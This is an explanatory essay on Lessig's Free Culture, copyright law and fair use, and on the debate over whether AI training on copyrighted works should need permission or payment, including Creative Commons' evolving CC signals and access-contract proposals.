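# Free Culture, Creative Commons and AI Training Data

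## What did Lessig argue in Free Culture?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence must copy vast numbers of books, pictures, songs and web pages to train their models. People disagree over whether the companies need the copyright owners' permission. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a pending case in which Disney and its co-plaintiffs accuse the image generator Midjourney of infringing copyright, both by copying their characters in training and by sending copies of them to subscribers. Midjourney answers that its copying was fair use.

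Many who see no need for permission to train AI on copyrighted work draw on an older argument about the internet, from Lawrence Lessig's *Free Culture* (2004). Lessig, then a law professor at Stanford, argued that copyright had grown from a narrow rule for publishers into one that required almost everyone to get permission.

### What copyright controls and what it leaves free

In the United States, copyright begins when an author fixes a work in a lasting form, for example by writing it down or taking a photograph. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, the owner then has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies, perform or display it in public, and prepare "derivative works" such as a translation or a film version. The owner is often not the author, because employers own what their staff create on the job, and writers and musicians sign their rights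 over to publishers and labels. Lawyers therefore speak of "rights holders". Copyright in a new work lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.

Copyright protects expression but not ideas, facts or methods, so anyone may explain a theory in their own words. People who buy a book may resell it. Works enter the public domain when their copyright expires, and in the US the public domain now includes everything published before 1931. Lessig and his allies call these works, along with whatever owners have chosen to share, the commons.

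Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without a licence. It has no fixed boundary. Courts weigh four factors, which the USPTO lists in *Copyright basics*: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much the user took; and the effect on the market for the work. The statute's examples include criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Judges decide case by case, usually after the copying has happened, so anyone who relies on fair use takes a risk.

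The European Union has no general rule of this kind and instead relies on specific exceptions. A 2019 directive includes two for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for scientific research, and the rights holder cannot forbid it. The second lets anyone else copy such works for mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For online material, a machine-readable notice is enough. Users therefore know the rule in advance, and owners who object to mining under the second exception have to act.

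### The farmers and the pirates

Lessig explains in the preface that he means "free" as in free speech or free markets, and that a free culture "is not a culture in which artists don't get paid". It gives creators property rights but limits them, so that later creators can build on earlier work without asking. The opposite is a permission culture, in which people can create only with the consent of the powerful or of earlier creators. Lessig argues against the belief that if a work has value, somebody must have a right to that value, which he calls "if value, then right", a phrase he takes from the law professor Rochelle Dreyfuss. Critics now call much the same view copyright maximalism.

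Lessig opens with a property case from the 1940s. American law had once held that landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. Thomas Lee and Tinie Causby, farmers in North Carolina, sued the federal government because low-flying military aircraft terrified their chickens, which flew into the barn walls and died. Under the old doctrine, every flight was a trespass against every farmer beneath it. The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in 1946. "Common sense revolts at the idea," Justice Douglas wrote. Lessig concludes that the law should cut back an old property right when a new technology extends it so far that it makes no sense.

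Lessig contrasts the Causbys' story with that of Edwin Armstrong, who invented FM radio while working for RCA. FM threatened RCA's hold on AM, and the company had power that the Causbys lacked. It used its patent lawyers and its influence with the regulator to hold back the better technology for years. Lessig argues that the film and record companies of 2004 were in the same position as RCA.

Lessig makes the Causby story more one-sided than it was. The Court rejected the farmers' claim to own the sky above their land, but it also agreed that flights this low and frequent had taken property from them and that the government owed them compensation. Lessig includes only a weaker version of this point, in a footnote.

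In the chapter "Pirates", Lessig applies the entertainment industry's accusation of piracy to its own history. He argues that if piracy means using other people's creative property without their consent, then film, recorded music, radio and cable television all began with it.

Thomas Edison's patent trust demanded that every film company take a licence by January 1909. Independents such as William Fox kept using unlicensed equipment, and film-makers moved to California partly to avoid enforcement of Edison's patents. Patents then lasted seventeen years, and Edison's had expired by the time federal marshals arrived in large numbers.

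With recorded music, the gap was in copyright law itself. In 1900 a composer controlled copies of the sheet music and public performances of the song, but it was unclear whether someone who recorded the song on a phonograph at home and sold copies owed the composer anything. The composer John Philip Sousa told Congress he wanted a share. In 1909 Congress gave composers a share, but once a composer had allowed one recording of a song, anyone else could record it for a fee set by law. This compulsory licence is the reason cover versions exist. By 1967 record producers, whose predecessors the composers had called thieves, were pleading with Congress to keep the licence.

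Radio stations had to pay a song's composer but not the performer on the record. Lessig imagines an unknown songwriter whose song Madonna turns into a hit. Every broadcast earns the songwriter money, while Madonna benefits only from any extra sales the airplay brings. From 1948, cable companies picked up television broadcasts and sold them to subscribers without paying for them. The Supreme Court twice held that they owed the copyright owners nothing. Congress took almost thirty years to settle the matter, again with a compulsory licence. Cable companies had to pay, but the law set the price so that broadcasters could not veto the new technology.

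None of the older owners could permanently stop others from using what they owned, but some were paid for that use. Edison's patents expired and performers received nothing from radio, while composers and the owners of television programmes were paid at a rate they had not chosen. This history is better evidence for allowing use without consent than for allowing it without payment.

### When every use became a copy

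Lessig's argument so far rests on precedent. In chapter ten, he also claims that the internet had changed the reach of copyright without anyone deciding that it should.

Lessig starts in 1790, when Congress passed the first federal copyright law. It protected maps, charts and books for fourteen years, renewable once for another fourteen, but only if the author registered the work. American publishers issued about 13,000 titles in the following decade, and authors registered 556. The law restricted only publishing, so anyone could copy out a poem by hand to learn it, translate a novel or adapt it for the stage without permission. Congress meant it to regulate the country's 174 publishers.

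The clearest account of the change that ended this arrangement comes from a much later essay, *Zombie Copyright* (Lessig, 2026), written for the fiftieth anniversary of the Copyright Act of 1976 as part of Lessig's case about AI. He describes the Act as a switch from opt-in to default protection. Before it, owners had to claim federal protection through formalities such as notice and registration. After it, a work was protected automatically as soon as somebody fixed it in tangible form. This simplifies the history slightly, since Congress kept the notice requirement until 1989 and the renewal requirement for older works until 1992. The change seemed harmless in 1976 because nearly everyone affected by copyright was in business.

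With the arrival of digital cameras and email, Lessig writes, sharing a photograph came to involve making many copies of a copyrighted work. Taking the photograph creates the work, and uploading it to a computer makes a copy. Emailing it to a friend makes another copy at each relay along the way. If she posts it on her blog, that makes another, as does every computer that loads the blog. No member of Congress anticipated this in 1976. Lessig quotes the copyright scholar Jessica Litman, who observed in 1995 that copyright now "touches everyone and everything".

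Free Culture illustrates the same idea with a circle representing all the possible uses of a printed book. Most of them, such as reading, lending or reselling it, make no copy, so copyright doesn't regulate them. A smaller area, mainly republication, falls under the owner's control, except for a thin sliver that is fair use. On a digital network every use makes a copy, so the unregulated uses also fall under the owner's control, and fair use is the only protection left for them. Reading a printed novel a tenth time never required a fair use defence, but an e-book's licence can cap the number of readings and copyright law will back up that limit. Lessig argues that the internet should make lawmakers rethink when copyright applies automatically, and calls this "perhaps the central claim of this book".

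Hardly anyone will face a lawsuit over an emailed snapshot, and Lessig concedes that the potential for control is not yet an abuse of control. His best evidence of harm is the case of Video Pipeline, a company that had put film trailers on tape for video stores for about fifteen years. When it began offering clips over the internet, Disney told it to stop. The company asked a court to declare its use fair, and Disney countersued for $100 million. Lessig thinks the legal question was close, but he complains that it arose at all and that a small firm had to risk its survival on the answer.

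### Defeat in the Supreme Court

Before he wrote the book, Lessig had tried to win part of the argument in court. In 1998 Congress added twenty years to copyright terms, for existing works as well as new ones. Lessig represented Eric Eldred, who published public-domain books online. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights only for "limited Times", and Lessig argued that this limit means little if Congress can keep extending the term. He also argued that a longer term can't encourage anyone to write a book that was already written in 1923, and that it hurts people who want to revive forgotten works. Of the 10,047 books published in 1930, only 174 were still in print by 2000. To digitise the others, a library would first have to trace their copyright owners, and no list of those owners exists.

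In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "limited" means confined within bounds, not fixed forever. The majority reasoned that Congress had applied every major extension since 1831 to existing copyrights and had a rational reason for this one, which aligned American terms with European ones. It also found that copyright has its own safeguards for free speech, because it leaves ideas free and allows fair use, a protection Lessig considers too thin. Lessig blames himself for the loss. His colleagues had urged him to show the justices how much damage the law was doing, but he had thought the constitutional logic would be enough.

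That episode is relevant to a serious criticism from the copyright side. Menell's *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* (2025) describes "free culture" as the view that free speech principles and fair use override much of the owner's right over derivative works. Menell, who teaches law at Berkeley, objects that scholars in this camp confuse what the law is with what they would like it to be. By his count, only one law professor filed a brief in a Supreme Court copyright case before 1990, and professors have since filed more than seventy, with over a thousand signatures. He argues that over the same years, scholars' readings of copyright have diverged widely from those of judges.

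*Free Culture* answers part of this criticism. Lessig says he is not calling the derivative right unjustified, and he explains in a footnote that he does not want to repeal copyright wherever it has spread, only that "we should have a good argument for its extending where it does". He also complains that advocates of free culture have let themselves be forced into relying on fair use. These are openly claims about what the law should become. In *Eldred*, though, he argued that the existing Constitution already supported his position. He was sure that any faithful reading would lead to it, but seven of the nine justices disagreed. Menell's warning applies most to people who cite *Free Culture* as if it described present law.

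### Remedies for Congress

In the afterword, Lessig proposed changes to copyright law. Owners would once again have to mark, register and renew their copyrights, and private registrars would compete to handle this, as they do for internet domain names. An owner who left a work unmarked would keep the copyright, but others could use the work until the owner complained, and would owe no penalty for earlier uses. Terms would be shorter, and Congress could never extend them retroactively. Lessig wanted the average term to return to about 32 years, as it was in 1973. The right to control derivative works would also be narrower. A novelist would keep the film rights to a new book for a limited time, but uses that nobody could foresee would fall under a statutory right to reuse.

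For music, Lessig distinguished people who downloaded songs instead of buying them from people who sampled before buying, looked for recordings no longer on sale, or shared what was free to share anyway. He suggested that out-of-print recordings might carry a low statutory fee, which would go into a trust for the artist. For the rest, he adapted a plan by William Fisher of Harvard to mark the files, count how often people shared them, and pay the artists from a tax. Lessig wanted this as a temporary supplement to copyright, limited to demonstrable harm. He expected file sharing to fade once subscribing to music became easier than managing a collection of files, and he was right. But the subscription services negotiated licences for their music with rights holders. Congress never enacted the tax, so the scheme that best fits the preface's promise about paying artists was never tried.

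### Creative Commons

Lessig did not expect politicians to listen soon. In 2001 he and several allies had founded Creative Commons, a nonprofit organisation, to get some of the same freedom with owners' consent. They took the model from software, where Richard Stallman had used copyright to keep programs open by requiring anyone who distributed a modified version to share the source code. Creative Commons wrote standard licences for other kinds of work, each with a legal text, a plain-language summary and machine-readable tags. Owners attached more than a million of these licences to works in the first six months. The novelist Cory Doctorow put his first novel online under one on the day it went on sale in shops, and the first printing sold out months earlier than the publisher expected. Lessig released *Free Culture* itself under a Creative Commons licence that allowed noncommercial use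 with credit.

Today Creative Commons builds six licences out of four conditions, and offers a separate tool, CC0, for owners who want to keep nothing back.

| Mark | What it means for the user |
|---|---|
| BY (attribution) | Credit the creator. All six licences include this. |
| SA (share alike) | Release any adaptation on the same terms. |
| NC (noncommercial) | Use the work only for noncommercial purposes. |
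| ND (no derivatives) | Pass on the original only; adaptations need permission. |
| CC0 | No conditions: the owner waives all rights and puts the work in the public domain. |

A work marked CC BY-NC-SA comes with three conditions. SA and ND never appear together, because SA applies only to shared adaptations, which ND forbids.

The licences work, as Creative Commons puts it, "on top of copyright, not instead of copyright". An owner can choose "some rights reserved" over the default "all" only because the law grants those rights. The conditions therefore bind only people who need permission, so someone whose copying counts as fair use may ignore them. This gap mattered little for novels and snapshots, but it became important once AI developers began copying the commons wholesale.

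## Why do Lessig and his allies say AI training should need no permission?

In October 2023 Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge interviewed Lessig for *Why AI and social media are causing a free speech crisis* (2023), an episode of Patel's podcast Decoder. Patel asked about the material that AI companies had scraped from the open internet to train their models. In the transcript, which the newsletter AIPressRoom reposted, Lessig answers that learning from creative work "should not be a copyright event", for machines as well as people. He meant that copyright law should not apply to learning at all, so nobody would have to ask permission for it or defend it in court.

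That is a claim about what the law should be, but when Patel pressed him, Lessig also said that training is already fair use, and he called this a legal conclusion rather than a policy preference. Patel thought the outcome was closer to 50-50, and Lessig conceded that a recent Supreme Court decision might have made it less certain than he had supposed. The two claims differ because fair use excuses copying case by case, while Lessig's preferred rule would take training out of copyright altogether.

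Lessig assumed that the developer had lawful access to the work, which rules out downloading novels from a pirate site. He also said he was "all for" a compulsory licence or some other way of compensating creators, but a little later he summed up his view as "Training is free." The two remarks are consistent only if a law other than ordinary copyright provides for the payment. He called it "crazy talk" to try to regulate AI through copyright.

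### Reading by machine

Lessig's main reason comes from *Free Culture*, where he objected that copyright reaches online reading only because computers make copies. He thinks the law should ignore that incidental copy, and he applies the same reasoning to training. He told Patel that copyright was a narrow range of controls that gave authors an incentive to write, and he doesn't think any of them are relevant to training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly argues in *AI and Copyright* (2025) that nobody should need "a permission slip to read a webpage", whether they use their own eyes or software.

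The law professor Robert Brauneis answers this argument at length in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024). He assumes a case that favours developers, a commercial model whose output does not closely resemble any work in its training data, but points out that human learning isn't free. Authors may borrow books, buy them second-hand or watch television funded by advertising, but they still pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from. No rule lets an aspiring novelist copy whole novels to learn how to write one.

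Brauneis also explains why the law leaves reading alone. Copyright controls copies tightly, public performances and displays more loosely, and private ones not at all. He thinks this makes sense only because people forget. If everyone could recall a page perfectly after one look, showing someone the page would be as good as giving them a copy, and Congress might never have exempted private showings. Music law already makes a similar distinction. An online service that picks the songs itself can use a statutory licence, but one that lets listeners choose any song must negotiate with the owner of the recording, because choosing songs at will is almost as good as owning them.

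Training exceeds these human limits. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion words in three months, and Brauneis calculates that a person reading 250 words a minute would need 76,000 years to get through them. Image models process each picture many times. In one common method, the computer adds visual noise to the picture in about fifty stages, and the picture is still recognisable in more than half of them. Brauneis accepts that these versions may exist too briefly to count as copies in law. But a person would need a lasting copy to do the same analysis, so he concludes that the machine is doing more than reading.

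Brauneis also objects that a machine is not an audience. People publish work for free because they hope to persuade readers, sell concert tickets, earn money from advertisements or make a name for themselves. All of these depend on a person who can react, remember and act on the memory. He acknowledges that a federal appeals court let television viewers use recorders that skipped the advertisements, but those viewers still watched the programme and could become fans.

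Lessig's allies argue that the law has already accepted machine copying on a huge scale. EFF argues that courts have long treated copying for analysis, indexing and search as fair use, and that this doesn't change "because a statistical model is doing the reading". Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt warned in September 2026 that a ruling against training would also weaken the protection for search engines, book scanning and text mining. A month later, in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (2026), McSherry and Noble of EFF announced a brief in the litigation against OpenAI on behalf of people who have no lawyer in the case, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities.

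A search engine also takes in more text than anyone could read, so scale alone can't make copying unlawful. But the rulings that protect search don't depend on the comparison with reading. The court that approved Google's scanning of millions of books considered what the copying was for and whether the search tool would harm the market for the books. Brauneis notes that it did not find that the computers were "just reading" them. A court could therefore protect search and still rule against a model that competes with the authors in its training data.

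Brauneis's argument also has the same form as Lessig's, so anyone who accepts Lessig's has to take it seriously. Lessig objected that a right that was harmless when it bound only publishers became unreasonable once computers made it bind everyone. Brauneis objects that machines that read everything may likewise make harmful a freedom that was harmless when only people could use it.

Lessig gave his critics another argument in the Decoder interview. When Patel asked about recommendation algorithms, Lessig refused to compare them with newspaper editors. He recalled that in 2017 ProPublica caught Facebook offering advertisers "Jew haters" as a category, which software had created without any human decision. He said people had to break "the tyranny of analogical reasoning". He was not talking about training, but if he rejects the comparison between algorithms and editors, he needs to explain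 why he accepts one between AI training and reading.

Lessig's condition of lawful access raises a related problem, because it doesn't follow from the analogy with reading. Reading a pirated book doesn't infringe copyright. As Brauneis points out, if training is just reading, a pirated copy would therefore do as well as a bought one. A 2026 post on a University of Akron blog adds that if learning excuses AI companies that download whatever they please, it excuses everyone else too. Lessig avoids that result only by adding a rule about how the developer got the work.

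Lessig's argument is stronger when he appeals to the purpose of copyright. Even if training is nothing like reading, he can argue that the law should give authors control over it only where they need that control as an incentive to write. That argument depends on how AI affects authors' incomes, which an analogy can't show.

### A statute written for another world

In his October 2026 essay on the 1976 Act, Lessig objects that the statute's words covered technologies Congress had not foreseen, and nobody answerable to voters had to ask whether the result made sense. He cites Justice Samuel Alito's complaint about *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination also covers sexual orientation. Lessig takes no side on that case but agrees that no one in 1964 had the question in mind. He thinks copyright is the most compelling example. When an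 old law covers a new technology by default, it creates winners and losers, and the side with better lobbyists then shapes what follows. In the internet's early years, record labels and Hollywood quickly got new legislation from Congress, while the public had few defenders in Washington.

AI raises at least one question of this kind, which is whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a copy of a book it was trained on. The weights record statistical relationships and not pages of text, yet researchers have extracted near-verbatim passages of some books from some models. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) finds the statute and case law "largely unhelpful" on the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to say that a model contains a copy only if someone can get the work out without much difficulty. They consider that unsatisfying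 as policy, although the answer may decide whether many models are legal. Lemley has represented defendants in the cases against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

The 1976 Congress was better prepared for new technology than this suggests. It defined copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". It also wrote fair use into the statute as a general test that judges could apply to uses it had not foreseen, so a judge who applies the test to AI training is doing what Congress asked. In an interview summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* (2026), Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard, who shares Lessig's doubts about using copyright against AI, calls fair use deliberately flexible.

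The argument can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) start from the same premise as Lessig but ask Congress for a new right. In an earlier paper with Andrew Ting, *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025), they define a learnright as an exclusive right to license works for AI training, and justify it on the grounds that AI systems can process information far faster and more cheaply than people can. Their proposal would at least leave the choice to elected legislators, as Lessig's complaint seems to require. Until Congress acts, though, courts have to decide, and Congress in 1976 did not intend a victory for either developers or owners.

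### Finding the owners

Lessig told Patel that copyright was "the most inefficient property system known to man", because nobody can tell who owns what or whom to negotiate with. *Free Culture* had made the same complaint on behalf of libraries that wanted to digitise old books. AI developers use far more works than any library. According to EFF, they train large models on billions or even trillions of works, often from the open web, and have no feasible way to identify all the rights holders, let alone sign a contract with each.

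A.B. 412, a Californian bill, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of EFF, in an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, objects that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list that developers could check their data against. Software companies can register code without revealing it to the public. On the open web, one picture may have a registered copyright while the next carries a Creative Commons licence, and often nothing on the page indicates which is which. The bill would require only disclosure, but a developer who wanted to buy licences would need the same missing information.

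Rights holders reply that licensing works. Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, presents it as a foundation of the industry in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026). Whether licensing is practical depends largely on which works a developer wants. EFF itself reports that Getty Images owns hundreds of millions of pictures, so a developer could license all of them in one deal. Finding the owners of blogs, forum posts and out-of-print books is hopeless. But being unable to find a million bloggers doesn't excuse a developer for failing to ask a large publisher it can easily find.

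Copyright law has also dealt with this difficulty before. Tushnet's notes on an April 2026 symposium at Berkeley, *Panel 6* (2026), record Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt saying that a right over copying is "sterile" if arranging a licence costs more than the licence is worth. Lawmakers and courts responded with compulsory licences, court-supervised blanket licences, and collecting societies that license thousands of works together. The European rule that lets owners opt out of text and data mining also spares developers the search for owners. High clearance costs are a good reason not to require consent for each work, but they don't show that the use should be free of charge.

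Lessig would rather fix the records of who owns what than rely on collecting societies, which he accuses of loving the confusion because it makes them necessary. He would start by granting copyright in pictures and texts that people make with AI, contrary to the Copyright Office's view, on condition that the AI system automatically registers each one with a record of who made it, when and how. Without that copyright, he fears, businesses will stop hiring artists and use AI pictures that nobody owns. He compares this to early America, where English books were cheaper than American ones because foreign authors had no copyright, so American authors campaigned for their foreign rivals to be protected. If Lessig's registries spread to other kinds of work, owners would become easier to find, and the argument from clearance costs would weaken.

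### Who would collect the fees

Lessig's allies also argue that a duty to license would favor the largest corporations. EFF's *Copyright Kills Competition* (2026) predicts that only they could build language models, because everyone else would have neither a store of their own data nor the money to buy access to someone else's. Its main example is Ross Intelligence, a startup that built an AI tool for legal research. Ross tried to license the summaries of court decisions that Thomson Reuters, a competitor, publishes on Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused and sued, and the lawsuit drove Ross out of business.

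Opponents of a permission requirement also expect artists to see little of the licensing money. Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win, It Will Further Entrench Big Tech* predicts that AI companies would pay one or two giant collecting societies, which would spend much of the money on administration and pass a tiny one-off sum to each artist. EFF points to music streaming. Google reportedly paid one label more than $400 million, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 percent of the company, but labels frequently failed to share such payments with their artists. In an interview summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, Tushnet expects publishers to write future contracts that give authors either nothing extra for AI training or "penny-a-year payments" like those musicians complain about now.

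In a direct reply to EFF, the copyright blogger Kip Currier (2025) argues that free use gives an unjust advantage to the same rich corporations, and he notes how willing they are to sue when they think someone has infringed their own AI content. Pasquale and Sun (2024), who want creators to be paid, think the leading AI firms are unlikely to offer compensation unprompted. Free data alone would not open the market either, because the largest models also need computing power that few companies can afford.

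The evidence from streaming gives good reason to worry about who negotiates and who gets left out, but it doesn't show that artists would be better off without payment, since even a small share of a licence fee is more than they get from a free use. If the labels keep too much, the fault lies in artists' contracts, which lawmakers could address directly. EFF prefers other remedies for the harms of AI, including stronger antitrust enforcement and better protection for workers. An article in Lawfare argues that copyright is a poor way to limit the power of big technology companies, because the largest copyright owners are also very big.

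### Payment without permission

The history in *Free Culture* points to a compromise between free use and a right to refuse. Owners generally lost their veto over radio and cable, but many got paid. Those who cite radio and cable as precedents for free training leave out the payments. Congress has since made special rules for satellite and internet transmissions. In the blog post *Compulsory License and AI Copyright* (2026), a writer who personally favours as much freedom as possible expects AI to go the same way.

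The parallel is imperfect because a model is trained on billions of works, and nobody can say afterwards how much a given answer depends on any one of them. A radio station knows which songs it played and a cable company knows which channels it carried, so payments can be divided according to use. A compulsory licence for AI would need another way to divide the money.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI companies earn $100 billion a year and Congress imposes a levy of 1%. That raises $1 billion. If every eligible work gets an equal share and administration costs nothing, the payments look like this:

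| Works sharing the fund | Each work | A novelist with 5 books | An agency with 1 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $500 | $100 million |
| 1 billion | $1 | $5 | $1 million |
| 1 trillion | a tenth of a cent | half a cent | $1,000 |

The agency always receives 200,000 times as much as the novelist, because every work earns the same share, whether it is a snapshot or a novel. A levy of 10% would multiply every payment by ten without changing that ratio. With a billion works in the fund, the novelist's $5 might not cover the cost of finding and paying her, which is Gervais's point about sterile rights. Limiting the fund to registered works would raise each payment but favour owners with staff to handle the paperwork.

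A levy would burden developers less than the private licences that EFF and Techdirt fear. A startup with $1 million in revenue would owe $10,000, a university that gives its model away would owe nothing, and competitors could not deny either of them access the way Thomson Reuters denied it to Ross. The plan therefore resolves most of the worry about competition but not the worry about artists.

To help artists, Congress would have to decide how to divide the money as well as how much to collect. It has done this once for music, in section 114 of the Copyright Act. When internet and satellite radio services pay the statutory fee for a recording, half goes to the owner, usually a label, and 45 percent goes to the featured performers, whatever their contracts say.

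## What does Creative Commons say about AI training, and why has it changed?

A levy on AI companies would need an act of Congress. Creative Commons (CC), the nonprofit Lessig co-founded, has looked for an approach it can develop itself. In 2023 it still argued, much as Lessig did, that training should not require permission. In 2025 it proposed that AI developers give something back for what they take, and since April 2026 it has been working on conditions that a court could enforce.

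### A noncommercial photograph in a commercial model

A clause in the CC licence means that it binds only people who need permission. *Creative Commons Statement on the Opt-Out Exception Regime* (Lazarova, Margoni and colleagues, 2021) points out that where an exception to copyright covers a use, "this Public License does not apply".

Suppose a photographer posts a picture online under CC BY-NC, which requires credit and forbids commercial use, and a company copies the picture to train a model it sells.

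| Situation | Does the noncommercial condition bind the company? |
|---|---|
| US; a court finds the copying to be fair use | No. |
| EU; the photographer has added nothing to the licence | No. The exception for commercial mining covers the copying, and a CC licence does not count as an opt-out from it. |
| EU; the photographer has also posted a machine-readable opt-out | Yes. The exception no longer applies, so the company needs the licence, which allows only noncommercial mining. |
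| Any country; no exception covers the copying | Yes. The licence gives no permission for commercial training, so the company may be infringing copyright. |

The European rows are based on the assumption that the mining exception covers generative AI. CC takes that view in a 2026 brief for policymakers, *Copyright & Generative AI Training*, but acknowledges that the scope of the exception is still debated.

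An opt-out would do much less for a photographer who had chosen CC BY. Once the exception no longer applied, the company would have to rely on the licence, and CC BY permits commercial use. The company might not even have to name her. According to guidance from Creative Commons, the noncommercial condition applies to every use that needs permission, but the other conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company that keeps its training data private may never have to meet those other conditions, unless the model it releases contains a copy of the picture.

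### A million faces from Flickr

CC first had to explain this to angry users in March 2019, after NBC News reported that IBM was using about a million photographs from the sharing site Flickr, many or all of them under CC licences, for a facial recognition project. CBS News reported that Jessamyn West, a librarian in rural Vermont, was surprised and angry to learn that IBM had her photograph of a couple eating ice cream with their two small daughters. IBM replied that it wanted to make facial recognition more accurate and was using the pictures for research, not commercially, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

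CC's statement, *Use and Fair Use*, offered the photographers little help. It said that fair use allows people to use all types of content freely, which overstated a rule that courts apply case by case. It also argued that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance, and that public policy should address those problems.

The episode supports that second argument. A stricter licence would have given West more control over her picture, but no control to the family in it. A later Creative Commons post explains that permission to reuse a photograph doesn't include permission to use the likeness of the people it shows, which other laws may govern. But the statement left open who would protect them. Open Future's *AI Commons* accuses CC of shifting responsibility to other legal and ethical organisations while the problem remained unsolved.

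CC went further the next year, when it told the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for copyright and patents, that any attempt to regulate AI was premature, especially through an overburdened copyright system (Creative Commons, 2020). It wanted the law to treat training as "non-infringing by default" if the developer had legitimate access to the works, the same condition that Lessig later set. It argued partly that training does not compete with the original works in any market. That was plausible in 2020 but became hard to defend once companies were selling models that write articles and draw illustrations.

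In January 2023, a group of artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney, which make image generators. The following month, a Creative Commons (CC) post argued that fair use should protect the training of these generators. In August, *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023) found "strong arguments" that it does in most cases. In November, CC told the U.S. Copyright Office the same in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023), reasoning that copying a picture to train a model has a fundamentally different purpose from the picture's original, aesthetic one.

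The August post also raised the concern that later changed CC's position. It listed creators' complaints about missing credit, lost income and a flood of machine-made work, and warned that some might stop sharing anything, under any licence. A court ruling that training is fair use would not reduce that risk and might increase it.

### Manners for machines

CC's response was a set of standard requests to AI developers, which it called CC signals and published as a draft in June 2025. They were for whoever looks after a large collection, such as an archive or a dataset project, and not for individual artists. Creative Commons proposed four elements:

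| Element | What the AI developer must do |
|---|---|
| Credit | Cite the dataset, and link to the collection when an answer draws on it traceably |
| Direct contribution | Give money or help to the keeper of the collection |
| Ecosystem contribution | Give money or help to the wider commons |
| Open | Use the material only in an AI system that meets a published standard of openness |

Every signal included credit, either alone or with one of the other three. Developers would work out their contributions "based on a good faith valuation" of how they used the material and what they could afford. None of the signals meant "no AI". According to the project's notes on GitHub, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was already preparing a way to opt out completely. CC signals were for people who wanted to allow AI use on certain terms.

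A signal could have legal force only where copyright applied and the person setting it held the rights or represented those who did. Elsewhere it depended on the developer's goodwill. CC described this as "defining manners for machines" and gave two reasons to expect developers to respect the signals. Web crawlers had for years mostly obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should not access, and people generally respect CC licences even though owners seldom go to court over them.

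Neither precedent is reassuring. CC acknowledged that violating its licences risks liability for infringement, while ignoring many of the signals would not. Its chief executive has since cited a report by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, which found that 30 percent of scrapes ignored robots.txt instructions. CC also argued that developers who disregard creators' wishes will eventually run short of new material. That is true of the industry as a whole, but a single company that ignores a signal gets all the benefit and bears only a fraction of the loss.

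### Why CC wanted enforcement

By December 2025, *CC Signals* (2025) described a pilot with Mozilla's dataset-sharing platform, where CC planned to test "some measure of legal enforceability". *Update on CC Signals* explained the change in April 2026. The people CC had consulted consistently told it that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". CC accepted this, and also accepted that conditional access is sometimes better than no access.

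Some of the pressure for change came from people who regretted the results of sharing freely. In discussions with Creative Commons, African participants complained that companies and institutions elsewhere were profiting from African language datasets and cultural knowledge, while the communities that produced them got little recognition or return. They singled out CC BY and CC0, the two most permissive options.

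CC gave two reasons for not writing a new version of its licences with a clause about AI. First, the licences deliberately impose no restriction beyond copyright, and CC's trademark policy forbids anyone who adds such a restriction to call the work CC-licensed. People can therefore rely on the label without reading the small print. Second, CC found its supporters split, perhaps irreconcilably, between those who regard any attempt to control AI uses that copyright leaves free as a betrayal and those who regard it as an imperative. Separate tools let CC experiment without forcing either group's answer on everyone who uses the licences. A new licence would also have come too late for the tens of billions of works already shared, because their existing licences are irrevocable.

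### A contract for the front door

The follow-up post, *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), describes what CC is building. Credit changes from a preference to a requirement. CC also wants opt-outs that leave room for libraries, archives and nonprofit research, and has proposed wording for this in the internet standard. Its most ambitious plan is a legal tool that would let the keepers of a collection set terms for access. Heavy users could face more conditions, while public-interest uses would face none.

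In the slides *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, Shanna Hollich, who manages training at CC, describes a standard contract for AI developers who want bulk access to a collection, for example by downloading a whole dataset. The first collections would consist of CC-licensed and public-domain material.

The contract avoids the gap in the licences because it governs access to the collection instead of copyright in the works. A museum owns no copyright in a seventeenth-century map, but it controls its own server, and a company that agrees to terms for downloading a million scans is bound by them even if copyright law would not restrict the copying. Lazarova and colleagues note that under European law a contract can override the exception for general text and data mining, but not the one for scientific research.

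A contract also binds only those who sign it. A developer who can crawl the museum's public pages for the same files, or copy them from another website, has little reason to sign. To make the contract worth signing, the museum must offer a much better service than crawling provides, or block crawlers.

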